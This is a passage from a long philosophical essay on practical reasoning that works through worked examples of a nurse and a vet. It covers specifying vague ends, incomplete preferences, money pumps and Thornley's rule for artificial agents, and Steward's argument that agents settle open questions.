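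Wiggins thinks that no one could write down the right answers in advance as rules. The wise person has to notice which of a situation's countless features bear on the kind of life she is trying to lead. Aristotle compares this to medicine and navigation, where practitioners must judge what suits the occasion. For example, a visitor may arrive wanting to be kind to a grieving friend, but that wish doesn't yet specify what she should do. She may then notice that the friend keeps returning to the washing-up, and see that kindness here means picking up a towel and saying very little.

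### Richardson's definition

Henry Richardson gave the idea its most exact form in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). The chapter *Specifying ends* contrasts specifying an end with two other ways of getting from an end to an act, which are finding a means and deducing the act from a rule. Deduction works only if the rule covers every possible case. Most of the ends and norms that people start from are not "absolute" in this way. For example, someone who aims to keep her promises is not committed to keeping every promise whatever happens.

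In *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, Furlan sets out Richardson's definition of specification as three conditions. Suppose someone replaces "a holiday every year" with "a restful holiday every year".

- Whatever satisfies the new version, read strictly, must also satisfy the old one, read strictly. Every restful holiday is a holiday, so the change passes.
- The new version must add something of substance about what, where, when, why, how, by what means, by whom or to whom. "A holiday in some years" fails, because it only changes "every" to "some". So does "a holiday every year except when work is busy", which makes an exception.
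- The addition must be relevant to the original. "A holiday every year that begins from an even-numbered platform" fails.

Furlan objects that Richardson wants a specified norm to stay true to the original and also to change its content, and that it can't do both. But staying true to the original requires only that whatever satisfies the new version also satisfies the old one. A week of hard climbing met the woman's original end but doesn't meet the specified one, so the content has changed. Everything that meets the new end also met the old one, so she hasn't swapped it for a different end. Paulo (2016), in *Specifying Specification*, discusses the method as a way to keep ethical theories stable while people develop and apply them, and that stability comes from the requirement to stay true to the original.

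The conditions define what counts as a specification, but many specifications of the same end will meet them. Richardson proposes choosing among these by a test of fit, which he first developed in his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986). The agent should choose the specification that fits best with all her other ends, and trained perception of the situation helps her see which of those ends are at stake.

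### A worthwhile holiday

A nurse has two weeks' leave in June and wants a worthwhile holiday. She also wants to do her job well and to be a better sister to her brother, whom she has hardly seen since their mother died. The table shows her end of having a worthwhile holiday from January, when she requests the leave, to the April evening when she books.

| Her end | What she has just decided | What met the previous description but not this one |
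|---|---|---|
| A worthwhile holiday | To go away | |
| A holiday that leaves her rested | What would make this holiday worthwhile | A hard trek over high passes |
| A holiday that rests her through slow walking somewhere quiet | What kind of rest she is after | A week asleep on a beach |
| The same, with her brother | Whose company belongs in it | The same walk alone |
| Six days along the Northumberland coast with him, at most eight miles a day | Where, how long and how hard | A fortnight in the Black Forest |

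The last column shows why no stage follows from the one before it. The trek would have been a worthwhile holiday, and the nurse might have come home exhausted and proud of having done it. She chooses a restful holiday because she notices that she has become short with her patients, and a holiday that left her more tired would fit badly with her wish to do her job well.

She switches from the beach to walking partly because of what she learned last summer, when she spent a week by the sea and lay awake thinking about the ward. She now has evidence that lying still does not stop her worrying, but the evidence does not establish that relief from worry is the rest she is looking for. She was also short of sleep, and the beach might have helped more with that.

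When she brings her brother in, two ends become more definite. "Being a better sister" might have meant ringing him every Sunday or helping with his rent. Now it means, for this year at least, spending six days with him. His bad knee sets the limit of eight miles. After that, her questions are about means, such as which train to catch, and she can answer them from a timetable.

The courier only had to learn whether the bridge was open, but the nurse could know exactly how each holiday would go and still have to decide which one was worthwhile.

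Richardson (1994), in *Ultimate ends*, also wants to show that people can deliberate like this about an *ultimate* end, such as a good life as a whole. To answer the suspicion that only philosophers take their deliberation so far, he writes stories about people whose decisions lead them to specify and adopt an ultimate end. He admits that the stories mostly trace the conclusions his characters reach and only hint at the groping that would lead to them. The stories make it believable that someone could deliberate in this way, but invented cases can't show how often anyone does.

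### Was the finer desire there all along?

A follower of Hume can say that in January the nurse already wanted a quiet walk with her brother, but didn't find this out until April. Fehige's *Instrumentalism* (2001) defends a theory of desire that supports this reply well. In its simplest form, something is dear to a person if she would be pleased when she fully and vividly represented it to herself, even if she isn't thinking of it now. A plumber mending a tap still cares about his children, because the thought of their being happy would delight him if he turned his mind to it. In January, the coast might already have pleased the nurse most if she had pictured it alongside the beach and the trek. If so, on this theory she had the more specific desire throughout and discovered it by deliberating.

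The reply is surely right about some cases, since people who say "that's what I wanted all along" are sometimes correct. Whether it covers all cases depends on whether there is always a definite answer to what would have pleased the person most. Fehige grants that his formula needs refining, because someone in a foul mood may not be pleased by anything, and someone who has lived in a cosy flat for years may feel nothing at the thought of it. He suggests asking what would please a person in a cool hour, when she is sober, awake and undisturbed. But the nurse may have many cool hours, and she might picture the trek with delight after a good shift but prefer the coast after a visit to her mother's grave. If the answer varies like this, she had several dispositions in January and no single desire that covered the case.

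Evidence from a neighbouring field suggests that answers often do vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) reports that people's judgements about imaginary moral cases are highly sensitive to the order in which they meet them, and that researchers have found the same in professional philosophers. Those experiments concerned moral judgements, not holidays, but they suggest a way to tell discovery from specification. If the nurse would have chosen the coast whatever order she considered the options in, she probably discovered a desire. If talking first to a friend who climbs would have led her to choose the trek, her deliberation contributed something that her January desires did not.

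The pleasure may also come after the judgement. Aristotle held, as Wiggins stresses, that we wish for the good because we think it good, rather than the reverse. The coast may delight the nurse in April *because* she has concluded that she needs rest. A defender of the discovery view can still say that in January she was already disposed to reach that conclusion. That may be true, but then her whole character and history account for what she did, and calling all of that a desire for a walk in Northumberland treats the outcome of her deliberation as its starting point.

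### Whether a higher end has to govern

If the nurse did decide something, a critic may ask what made her decision better than a coin toss. If she specified "worthwhile" as "restful" for the sake of a further end, she was still serving a goal she already had. If she did it for the sake of nothing further, her choice looks arbitrary. Richardson's chapter *Ends in deliberation* (1994) calls a related worry the "source obstacle". The worry is that, since some ends override or regulate others, the highest of them must be beyond the reach of deliberation.

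Crifasi (1998), in *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics?*, defends the idea of a highest end against Wiggins. He argues that such an end need not be a universal rule, because circumstances would still affect how, or whether, a person could realize it. The wise person would therefore still have to appreciate the situation. This is a fair correction to anyone who thinks a highest end would make practical wisdom unnecessary, but it does not show that the end would settle the nurse's question. If the end is as broad as "a good life", it needs specifying as much as "a worthwhile holiday" does, and the critic can ask again what governs the specification. It is hard to believe that an end narrow enough to favour the coast over the trek is what she wants above all else.

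In *Practical coherence* (1994), another chapter of the book, Richardson answers that when someone moves from a norm to a conclusion that doesn't strictly follow, her other norms can support the move, even if they aren't higher than the first. The nurse's work and her brother both give her reason to choose the coast, although neither is a higher end than having a worthwhile holiday. An adventure that used up the patience she needs on the ward would have fitted badly with her work, which is a reason against it, though not proof that she should reject it.

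Fit has its own difficulties. Furlan reports the complaint that specifying conflicting principles requires a prior ranking, since something has to explain why one gives way and not the other. The nurse could have kept the trek and specified "being a better sister" as a weekly phone call, which would also have made her ends consistent. The dissertation *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001) raises the problem that a minor change of circumstances can radically alter which set of ends is the most coherent, so a person who always pursued the best fit might keep changing course. If the brother's knee improved in May, or flights to the Alps became cheap, the nurse would have to decide again, unless her earlier decision counted for something.

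These difficulties are evidence against the idea that fit always picks out one specification, but they don't show that specification is arbitrary. Fit rules out many options, including any holiday that would send the nurse back to work more exhausted than she left. Choosing such a holiday would be a mistake she could recognize, though more than one reasonable choice may remain.

### Means by another name

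One might accept all of this and deny that it has anything to do with ends. If walking with her brother is part of the nurse's worthwhile holiday, then she chose the walk as a way to have one, and choosing parts looks like a kind of choosing means. Candace Vogler's theory of action makes this point precise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, Vogler thinks that always, or almost always, when someone has a reason to act, she has a "calculative" reason, which is that the act is a step towards completing something she is doing. Some steps are means and others are parts. For someone making a persimmon and hazelnut salad, buying the watercress is a means, while chopping the nuts is a part. Both are rational for the same reason, which is that they get the salad made.

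The salad, though, has a recipe. Because the cook knows what the finished dish is, she can check whether chopping nuts is a step towards it, and she is being irrational if she goes on chopping after she has dressed the salad. Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, describes a project that had no recipe. In the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and the contractor Matra Transport invested about half a billion francs in Aramis, a transport system that was supposed to carry each passenger from station to station without changes or intermediate stops. Millgram's response to someone who wants to build such a system is "build what?" Nobody could ask suppliers to bid for a part until designers had decided what the whole was to be. Vogler's account applies to every part once there is a design, but the design itself did not come from working out the steps towards a known result.

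In *Two Conceptions of Instrumental Thought*, O'Connell (2024) argues that what counts as a means depends on how the agent conceives of her end and why she pursues it. If he is right, her end must already be definite enough before she can make even a simple choice of means. Sleeping pills would be a means to the nurse's holiday if she conceived of it as catching up on sleep, but not if she conceived of it as time with her brother.

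The dispute is partly verbal, and Richardson expects some readers to think he has won only a verbal victory. One can call the parts of an end "means", but doing so does not make the end more specific. Someone who knew that the nurse wanted a worthwhile holiday, and knew every fact about trains, weather and knees, still could not have deduced a trip to the coast.

### What a vague end leaves open

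The view rules out the claim that a final end, as the agent has it before she deliberates, fixes her act once we add her factual beliefs and a decision rule. In January, her wish for a worthwhile holiday fits both a utility function that puts the trek at 10 and the coast at 6 and one that puts the trek at 6 and the coast at 10, with staying at home at 0 in each. If the coast is certain but there is a 20% chance that the trek will fall through and leave her at home, the trek's expected utility on the first function is 0.8 × 10 = 8, which beats the coast's 6. On the second it is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, which loses to the coast's 10. Her end, her beliefs and the rule of maximizing expected utility therefore don't determine which holiday she takes until she has decided what would make one worthwhile. When she settles on rest, she discards the first function.

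A decision theorist can accept this and say that the nurse began with incomplete preferences and that her deliberation ruled out some of the utility functions that fitted them. This describes the change well, but she cannot use the theory to decide which functions to rule out, because all of them satisfy its axioms.

The claim that her end determines what she does is more plausible in the other senses of "determine". The wish for a worthwhile holiday *caused* her to ask for leave, think about where to go and eventually book. It also supports a rough *prediction*. Every utility function in the set ranks both holidays above staying at home, so her ward manager can safely plan on her being away in June, although he could only guess where. By April her specified end nearly fixes what she does, and someone who knew it could predict which stretch of coast she would visit.

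These arguments also don't show that the nurse's choice was undetermined. Her other ends, her tiredness, what she noticed on the ward and the order in which she thought of things may together have left her only one way to specify her end. Richardson's test lends some support to this possibility, because it makes the right specification depend on everything she cares about. But an observer who wanted to infer her choice from these facts would need to know far more than her final end. He would also have to avoid dating her desires too early. A friend who says in July that she wanted a quiet week with her brother correctly describes the end she had when she booked. If he says that she had wanted it since January, he may be crediting her with a desire that she formed only in the spring.

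## The view that conflicts between values are settled only in choosing

The nurse's end was vague, and making it definite removed most of her difficulty. But someone can know exactly what she wants from each of two ends and still find that they favour different acts. Suppose a vet has two job offers. She cares about interesting work and time with her family, and has a clear idea of both. Job A, at a teaching hospital, is fascinating but leaves her few free evenings. Job B, at a village practice, is more routine, but she would be home by five. Some philosophers think that the values she has before she chooses don't settle which job she should take, and that if anything settles it, her choice does.

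### Why a ranking of values is not enough

The vet could score each job out of ten, giving A 10 for interest and 5 for time, and B 6 and 9. The simplest way to combine the scores is to rank the two values and use the lower-ranked one only to break ties. If interest comes first, A wins. But a job with 6.1 for interest and 0 for time would also beat B, so she would give up every evening for a tenth of a point of interest. Hardly anyone puts interest that far above time, and ranking time first has the same problem in reverse.

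Weighting the two values avoids this. Let *w* be the weight on interest and 1 − *w* the weight on time. A's total is 10*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 + 5*w*, and B's is 6*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 3*w*. A beats B only if *w* is more than 0.5, so if the vet can honestly say that interest matters more to her than time, point for point, she should take A.

Suppose the vet is also offered a third job, A-minus, at a branch of the same hospital, with slightly duller cases and a longer drive. It scores 9 and 4, for a total of 4 + 5*w*, so it beats B only if *w* is more than 0.625. Knowing that interest matters more to her is no longer enough. Like Heylighen's shopper, she also needs to know how much more, and she may have no idea. If interest matters three times as much, *w* is 0.75 and A-minus beats B by 7.75 to 6.75. If it matters one and a half times as much, *w* is 0.6 and B wins by 7.2 to 7.

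### A range of weights

She may still be able to rule out extreme weights. Suppose every weight from 0.3 to 0.8 fits everything she cares about, and no weight outside that range does. We can then say she prefers one job to another if the first scores higher at every weight in that range.

| Weight on interest | A | B | A-minus | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.5 | 8.1 | 5.5 | B, A, A-minus |
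| 0.55 | 7.75 | 7.35 | 6.75 | A, B, A-minus |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6.6 | 8 | A, A-minus, B |

A beats A-minus by one point under every weight, so she prefers A to A-minus. How each compares with B changes within the range of weights, so she ranks neither against B, and her preferences are incomplete.

This differs from indifference. If the vet were indifferent between A and B, her weight would be exactly 0.5, and taking a point off each of A's scores would make her prefer B, which it doesn't do with her range of weights. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses the same test to separate indifference from what he calls a preferential gap, which persists under at least some small worsening of either option. A does best against B at a weight of 0.8, where it leads by 2.4 points, so she would prefer B if A lost more than 2.4 points on each value. She would prefer A only if it gained more than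 1.6 points on each value. An observer who knew her range could predict that she would turn down a very bad version of the hospital job, but not which of the two original offers she would accept.

The American philosopher Isaac Levi built a theory of rational choice for people in her position. He denies that there is always a single ranking of an agent's values, and he holds that a rational act need only be "admissible", not the best. In *Choice and Foreknowledge*, a chapter of his book *Hard Choices* (1986), he sketches a test on which an option is admissible if it comes out best on at least one of the ways of evaluating options that the agent's commitments permit. A and B are both admissible, but A-minus isn't as long as A is available, because A beats it on every permissible evaluation.

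Levi's test is stricter than a rule that only forbids the vet to take a job when she prefers another available one. Suppose job C scores 7.5 and 6.5, for a total of 6.5 + *w*. She doesn't prefer A to C, since C beats A by 6.8 to 6.5 at a weight of 0.3, and she doesn't prefer B to C, since C beats B by 7.3 to 6.6 at a weight of 0.8. The weaker rule therefore allows her to take C. But at every weight either A or B beats C, so Levi's test excludes it. As with the courier, what she may do depends on her decision rule as well as her values.

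Levi thinks that a person often has to choose without balancing her values against each other. The vet may accept B and still think that nothing determines how interest should be weighed against time. Her choice then settles where she works but not the conflict between her values. Other philosophers think that choosing can settle the conflict too.

### Assigning weights

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick describes a person who has reasons for each of two acts and feels that she could do either. As she thinks it over, she comes to regard some of the reasons as weightier. Nozick suggests that she is giving the reasons these weights, not discovering weights they already had. In his words, the process "not only weighs reasons, it (also) weights them". Psychology or the vet's upbringing may explain why interest and family are reasons for her, but on this view there is no fact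 about exactly how much each counts against the other until she decides. Nozick compares her to a quantum system that is in a mixture of states until someone measures it, but only to show that the idea is coherent, not to derive free will from physics.

Nozick says that if the vet takes B, her reasons for B caused her to take it, and that if she had taken A, her reasons for A would have caused that. Whichever she takes, people who look back on the decision will correctly name a cause. He concludes that an act can have a cause without being causally determined. But the weights could be missing from her values even if her mood that day determined how she set them. Clarke, in *An Agent-Causal View of Free Will* (1990), defends a related view that agents themselves cause the orderings of the reasons for which they act.

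A decision may narrow the range of possible weights without fixing an exact one. When the vet takes B, she makes time count for at least as much as interest, which narrows her range from 0.3–0.8 to 0.3–0.5. Nozick thinks such results form a framework for later decisions, much as a court's ruling guides later courts, which may overturn it if they have a reason to. So if the practice offers her a research project next year that would take up her evenings, we should expect her to be inclined to refuse, because she brings the narrower range to that decision.

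But if no weight guided the first decision, it seems no better than tossing a coin. Nozick answers that a decision can be "self-subsuming", which means that the weights it assigns may support a general principle that calls for both the act and those weights. In taking B, the vet might adopt the principle that people come before achievements, which favours both the village practice and giving a lot of weight to time with her family. But she could have taken A and adopted the principle that one should never waste a talent, which would have supported itself equally well. *Nozick on Free Will and Tracking Value* (2019), a teaching handout, raises this objection and reports that Nozick eventually rejected his proposal because he doubted that self-subsumption makes the assignment of weights any less arbitrary. A further problem in the handout is what causes the act. If the cause is the agent's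 *accepting* certain reasons, we need to know what caused her to accept them, and further reasons with further weights would raise the same question again.

These are serious problems for Nozick, who wanted to show that free choice gives human beings a special value. They matter less to the claim that exact weights are missing before the choice. If the weights are missing, we should expect a person to supply them somewhat arbitrarily.

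### Creating a reason

Ruth Chang, in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, gives the will a more limited role. She imagines someone choosing between a career as a philosopher and one as a trapeze artist. After long investigation, this person is practically certain that her reasons have "run out", meaning that they do not give her most reason to choose either career. It still seems sensible for her to go on deliberating, and odd for her to just pick one. Yet if her reasons also run out when she is choosing between chicken pot pie and roasted squab for dinner, she may just pick one, and it would be silly to agonize. Chang argues that the greater importance of careers doesn't explain this difference, because it doesn't give the chooser anything further to find out once she is practically certain that her reasons have run out.

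Chang's own explanation is that deliberation can have a second stage. In the first, a person considers her *given* reasons, which come from facts about the options or from her desires. If these don't settle the choice, she can create a new reason by an act of will. The future acrobat might take her secret delight in wearing sequins as a reason for joining the circus, and this reason, added to her given ones, may give her most reason to join. She thereby makes herself the sort of person for whom the circus is the right career. Choosing a dinner doesn't shape who most people are in this way, although Chang allows that it might for a great chef.

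The vet could do the same by taking her daughter's company as her reason for choosing B. This may look like counting one reason twice, since she already considered her daughter when she scored the jobs. Chang answers that one consideration can supply two reasons if they have different sources, just as an apple can exert both a gravitational and an electromagnetic force on another object.

Critics say that if people could create reasons, they could justify anything. The philosopher Gerald Cohen's example is a Mafioso who wills himself a reason to murder a rival. But on Chang's account, people can create reasons only when their given reasons have run out, and the Mafioso's given reasons already forbid the murder. Similarly, the vet can't will herself into having most reason to take A-minus over A. Chang concedes that when reasons have run out, a person has no reason to create one new reason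 rather than another. So an observer who knew all the vet's given reasons could predict her choice no better than he could predict a coin toss, though he could predict more once she had committed herself.

Chang notes that some philosophers, including Richardson, think reasons seem to run out only because we haven't specified them fully. This will be true of some hard choices. Perhaps the vet realizes that by "time for my family" she means putting her daughter to bed, and the hospital turns out to have no late shifts. But if she could reasonably specify the value either as bedtimes or as long holidays, and these favour different jobs, her reasons don't settle which job to take until she chooses a specification.

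### Trading down

Incomplete preferences can leave an agent worse off. Suppose the vet has accepted A when the village practice offers her B. She doesn't prefer A to B, so she may switch. Then the hospital's branch offers her A-minus. She doesn't prefer B to A-minus, so she may switch again. If she does, she ends up with a job that is a point worse on each value than A.

Unlike the fruit trader with cyclic preferences, who preferred what she was getting at every trade, the vet could have refused either switch. Gustafsson calls this a non-forcing money pump and points out that it would be a poor scheme for an exploiter, who might only end up having swapped B for A. Still, the vet's preferences permitted each step, and the steps together left her worse off by her own standards.

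The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a rule that prevents this. An agent who has turned down an option must not then take anything they like less than that option. Once the vet has given up A for B, the rule forbids A-minus, so she stays at the village practice.

Thornley proves that the rule never makes her act against her preferences, as long as she knows what offers are coming, can reason backwards from the last of them, and has transitive preferences. Say that she gives up A in order to choose between two other jobs, X and Y. She would do this only if at least one of them is no worse than A. Now suppose that X is worse than A, so the rule requires her to take Y, even though she prefers X to Y. Since Y is worse than X and X is worse than A, both jobs are worse than A, and she would never have given up A. The proof extends to longer series of offers.

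Now imagine a second vet with exactly the same values and the same range of weights. Nobody ever offered her A.

| | Already turned down | Current offers | May accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vet | A | B or A-minus | B |
| Second vet | Nothing | B or A-minus | Either |

The two women have the same preferences and options and follow the same rule, but the rule allows the second to take a job that the first may not. An observer has to know what each woman has turned down to work out what she is free to do.

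A defender of utility functions could try to include the history in the outcomes, so that "A-minus after turning down A" is worse than plain "A-minus". The same move rescued the Allais choices, and it carries the same risk here. To limit such moves, Gustafsson treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference, and he argues that it is irrational to care whether one could have had something better earlier. Chang is more sympathetic to the influence of the past. She observes that someone who has picked one option over another arguably has most reason afterwards to refuse a slightly worse version of the option she passed up, since otherwise she could be money-pumped.

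### Whether anything forces preferences to be complete

Thornley uses his rule in a larger argument about artificial agents. Some writers on AI safety had claimed that certain theorems prove that an agent is liable to follow a *dominated* strategy unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. A dominated strategy is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley replies that there are no such theorems. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's both assume completeness as an axiom, and neither concerns losses. The "Dutch book" arguments do concern sure losses in betting, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which is about dominated policies, comes closest, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

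That leaves money-pump arguments, which need further assumptions. The one for completeness assumes, among other things, that the agent won't follow a rule like Thornley's. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms depend on completeness and so fail without it. This is true of Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity and for the version of independence that the usual proof needs. But his arguments against cycles of strict preference and for a weaker version of independence don't use completeness.

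Some critics think Thornley is right only about wording. They say that every theorem has conditions, and that nobody denies there are theorems about voting just because those theorems make assumptions about what a good voting system would be. One critic offered a small theorem. If an agent has a price for moving from any state of the world to any other, and no series of moves ever returns it to its starting state with less money, then it cannot have cyclic preferences. But as the critic acknowledged, an agent with a price for every move already has complete preferences. He and Thornley ended up agreeing about what the mathematics shows, but not about whether earlier writers had misdescribed it.

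Gustafsson replies that when the vet compares B with A-minus, A is no longer available, and her having turned it down is a sunk cost. He thinks only her preferences between the remaining jobs should guide her. On this principle she may take A-minus, so the mistake must have come earlier, when she gave up A. He concludes that it is irrational to exchange A for a choice between B and A-minus, even if she then takes B, and he uses this to build a stronger money pump that forces people with incomplete preferences into a loss. This conclusion is demanding, because a vet who could get B only through a choice that also included A-minus would have to stay at the hospital, even though she doesn't prefer A to B. It seems at least as reasonable to let her consider what she gave up. Gustafsson also objects that a wish to avoid money pumps can't by itself justify Thornley's rule, because completing one's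 preferences would avoid them too.

Thornley replies that Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, while he is asking what capable agents will in fact do. An agent that remembers its past choices could follow the rule whether or not the rule is rationally justified, and would then be safe from every money pump used to argue for completeness. Thornley seems to be right about what agents will do. Completing one's preferences is also risky, since a person who fills the gaps carelessly may create a cycle and become easier to exploit than before.

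*Why Not Subagents* also argues that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make contracts or commitments that complete them. If the vet's concern for interest and her concern for time each had a veto over any change, she would refuse to switch from A to B, because A is more interesting, and so she might miss a later chance to switch from B to an improved version of A. Both concerns would be better served if they made a bargain in advance. Thornley grants that an agent with such short-sighted vetoes follows dominated strategies, but replies that using these vetoes is only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences. His own rule would allow the vet to switch to B.

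Another worry is that an agent following Thornley's rule will gradually lose its freedom, because each option it turns down rules out others. Critics call this trammelling. A comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a formal treatment of the subject, alleges that the paper's proposal merely does all the trammelling at the start. Thornley accepts that the agent will come to act as if its preferences were complete, but only after it has turned down a wide enough array of options, which might take very long or never happen. The vet's case shows how much freedom can remain. After she has chosen B over A, someone offers her job D, which scores 9 and 6. D isn't worse than A, and she does not rank it against B, so Thornley's rule lets her take either B or D. If Nozick is right that her first choice set a precedent, she now gives interest a weight of no more than 0.5, and on any weight below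 0.5 she should keep B. The two accounts therefore differ over D, although she should refuse A-minus on both.

### Reading the weights off the choice

Many people will find this account needlessly complicated. They would say that the vet took B, so time with her family must have mattered more to her. A weight on interest of, say, 0.4 would have led her to choose B over A and also to turn down A-minus, so there is no need to suppose that she lacked such a weight before she chose.

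But this explanation is circular, like the onlooker's remark that the courier must have valued a quiet ride. If the vet had taken A, the same people would have put her weight at 0.6. Nozick notes a similar problem with the claim that we always do what we most prefer. *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals* uses chess to illustrate the problem. Early in a game, players judge positions by things like their number of pieces, control of the central squares and time left on the clock. A player may trade these off differently in different positions, and even in two games that reach the same position against the same opponent. According to the paper, this suggests that the trade-off results from the player's decision rather than motivating it. This is plausible if nothing else differs between the games, but the player may be more tired in one of them or need only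 a draw.

To escape the circle, the objector has to find the vet's weight in some other way, by asking her or by watching her make a different choice. The claim that she has a single fixed weight can then turn out to be false. Suppose she chooses A over B, accepts a switch from A to B a month later, and then refuses to switch back to an improved A that scores 10.5 and 5.5. Her first choice requires a weight of at least 0.5, and her refusal requires one of at most 0.4375. No single weight fits both, but her range of 0.3 to 0.8 does. The objector may say that her weight changed, and people do change their minds. But if he supplies a new weight whenever the old one fails, he is again inferring the weights from the choices.

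The tests might also agree. Perhaps the vet turned down a well-paid weekend post in the spring because she wanted to be at home, so her friends expected her to choose B in the autumn, as she did. The objector can then say, without circularity, that an existing preference explains the choice. Nozick replies that the earlier test was itself a decision. When she turned down the weekend post, she may have *given* her family the weight that she later brought to the choice of job, in which case the test created the preference it seemed to reveal.

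Because of this reply, the objector can't prove that the weight existed before the choice, but Nozick can't use the reply to prove that it didn't. If any test may create the weight it measures, agreement between tests is consistent with both views. Better evidence would come from giving people with similar values different first choices and checking whether their weights later diverge. If they did, the first choices would have helped to create the weights; otherwise, the weights probably existed already. On either view, the vet's friends can predict what she will do in the autumn if they know what she did in the spring, but knowing only that she loves her work and her family isn't enough.

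## The view that the agent settles the matter by acting

On Nozick's account, the vet's choice, not her existing values, fixed how much her family counted against her work. Her mood that morning could still have made her choice of the village practice inevitable. The British philosopher Helen Steward rules this out. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) she argues that nothing that exists before an action, in the agent's mind or anywhere else, ensures that it happens. Her claim covers close decisions like the vet's, but also the courier who is 70% confident of the bridge and has every reason to take it, as well as cows, spiders and people who scratch their heads without thinking.

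### Steward's argument

Our world is deterministic if every possible world that has the same laws of nature and exactly matches ours at one moment matches it at every moment. Randolph Clarke gives this definition in *Agency and Incompatibilism* while reviewing Steward's argument against determinism, which Antony Eagle quotes in outline in *AJP Book Note*. Steward argues that the future isn't open if determinism is true, but is open if some animals move themselves. Since some animals do move themselves, Steward concludes that determinism is false.

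The controversial step is the one from self-moving animals to an open future. Steward supports it as follows.

- An animal moves itself only if something is up to it when it acts, such as whether, when, where or how it moves.
- For a question to be up to an agent, the agent must settle it by acting.
- Nobody can settle a question that is already settled.
- If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature settled every question long ago.

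A deterministic world would therefore contain no agents. It could still contain causes, such as wind rippling a pond.

Steward thinks that agents settle things in a strict sense. A question stays open as long as the laws and everything that has happened so far allow either answer, and an event settles it when one of the answers becomes impossible. Cohen (2015) explains this in *Agential Settling Requires a Conscious Intention* with a series of times, which we can apply to the courier. At noon, it is possible that she will be on the bridge at 12:04 and possible that she won't. At 12:02 something happens that makes it impossible for her to be anywhere else at 12:04. That event settles the question, and nothing at 12:03 can settle it again, even if it helps to carry her onto the bridge. Steward accepts that people also use the word more loosely. When four dominoes fall in a row, we might say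 that the third settled whether the fourth would fall, although the push on the first had already made that inevitable.

In *Free Will* (2023), an interview with the philosopher Stephen Law, Steward says that the laws of nature apply fully to her, but questions whether they dictate what she does or only constrain it. Law suggests that we have inductive evidence for determinism, because when a planet leaves its predicted path, astronomers typically find another body pulling on it. Steward answers that planets are unusually orderly. If she let go of a $100 bill in St Mark's Square, she could not predict where it would land, even if she knew the wind's speed and direction. This is a fair reply to Law's induction, but it isn't evidence that the bill's path is undetermined, since a determinist would also expect the path to be too complicated to predict.

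### Searle's gap

In *Rationality in Action* (2001), the American philosopher John Searle says that we do not normally experience our reasons as causally sufficient for our decisions. He calls this "the gap". Raimo Tuomela, in a review of the book, distinguishes three places where Searle finds it. First, the vet has her reasons but still has to decide. Second, once she has decided on the village practice, she still has to start writing her letter of acceptance, and weak-willed people often fail at this point. Third, once she has started, she has to keep going until she finishes.

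Her experience is weak evidence about what causes her decision, because most of what happens in her brain is hidden from her and she could fail to notice a sufficient cause. Searle doesn't claim that the experience proves there isn't one. Searle (2007) describes a "flat inconsistency" in what people believe. We think that every event has sufficient earlier causes, but also that the causes of some of our own actions are not sufficient. He thinks we can't give up the second belief because we presuppose it whenever we deliberate. He also considers a gap in the brain itself, where its total state at one moment would not be enough to produce its state at a later one. According to Freeman, in *Can rationality be kicked into a gap?*, Searle admits that this only states the problem of free will better.

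Tuomela objects that the gap closes whenever someone acts successfully. If a man opens a window because he intends to air the room, his state of mind was, in that particular case, a sufficient cause of his opening it. No general law follows, since another man in the same kind of state might be too weak-willed to get up. But Tuomela counts the intention as part of the cause, and he accepts that the man's desires and beliefs did not cause him to form that intention. So even if Tuomela is right, the gap between reasons and decision remains.

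### When a want causes a movement and nobody acts

The courier whose excitement sent her swerving onto the bridge is an example of what philosophers call a deviant causal chain. Davidson gave the classic example, although he defended the belief-desire theory. A climber is holding another person on a rope, and his weight endangers her. She wants to be rid of him and knows she could do it by loosening her grip. This want and this belief make her so nervous that her hands loosen and he falls, but she does not drop him intentionally.

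In *Agency time and naturalism*, the British philosopher Jennifer Hornsby (2017) criticizes theories like Davidson's for treating actions as effects of mental states. She thinks this is a more basic fault, because once a person's mental states have caused her body to move, there seems to be nothing left for *her* to do. Hornsby also asks what conceptions of time and causality we need to understand agency.

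John Bishop defends the causal theory and tries to repair it by adding conditions. One is that feedback from the movement must reach the agent's own central processes, which is meant to rule out a case in which a kindly, all-knowing outsider sees what someone intends and produces the right movements for her. Steward (2014), in *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee*, answers that the feedback might reach the person's brain and the outsider might read it there and make the adjustments himself. To rule out this case too, Bishop would have to require that the *agent* use the feedback, and then his definition of action would presuppose an agent who acts.

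Steward also argues that we often act without a prior want or intention. For example, nobody forms a separate intention to type each letter of a word. Buckareff (2013), reviewing *A Metaphysics for Freedom*, replies that a lasting intention to type can guide the fingers as they move, because a cause can operate at the same time as its effect. This answers the typing example well, but it doesn't tell us how to exclude the outsider.

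The climber example shows that we can't define an action as a movement caused by a fitting desire and belief, but it doesn't show that actions are open in Steward's sense. A deterministic world could contain one climber who lets go on purpose and another whose hands slip, and in both cases earlier conditions would have ensured the fall. Clarke makes the general point that determinism is not a theory of what causes or actions are. Someone could agree with Steward that agents themselves cause their movements and still think earlier events ensured that they would.

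### Two kinds of settling

Clarke's own objection is that a person can settle now what was, in another way, settled long ago. He imagines reading about whether Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy, talking to knowledgeable people, and then making up his mind, which settles what he believes. Even if determinism is true and conditions at the beginning of the world ensured that he would form this belief, his mind was not made up until he made it up himself.

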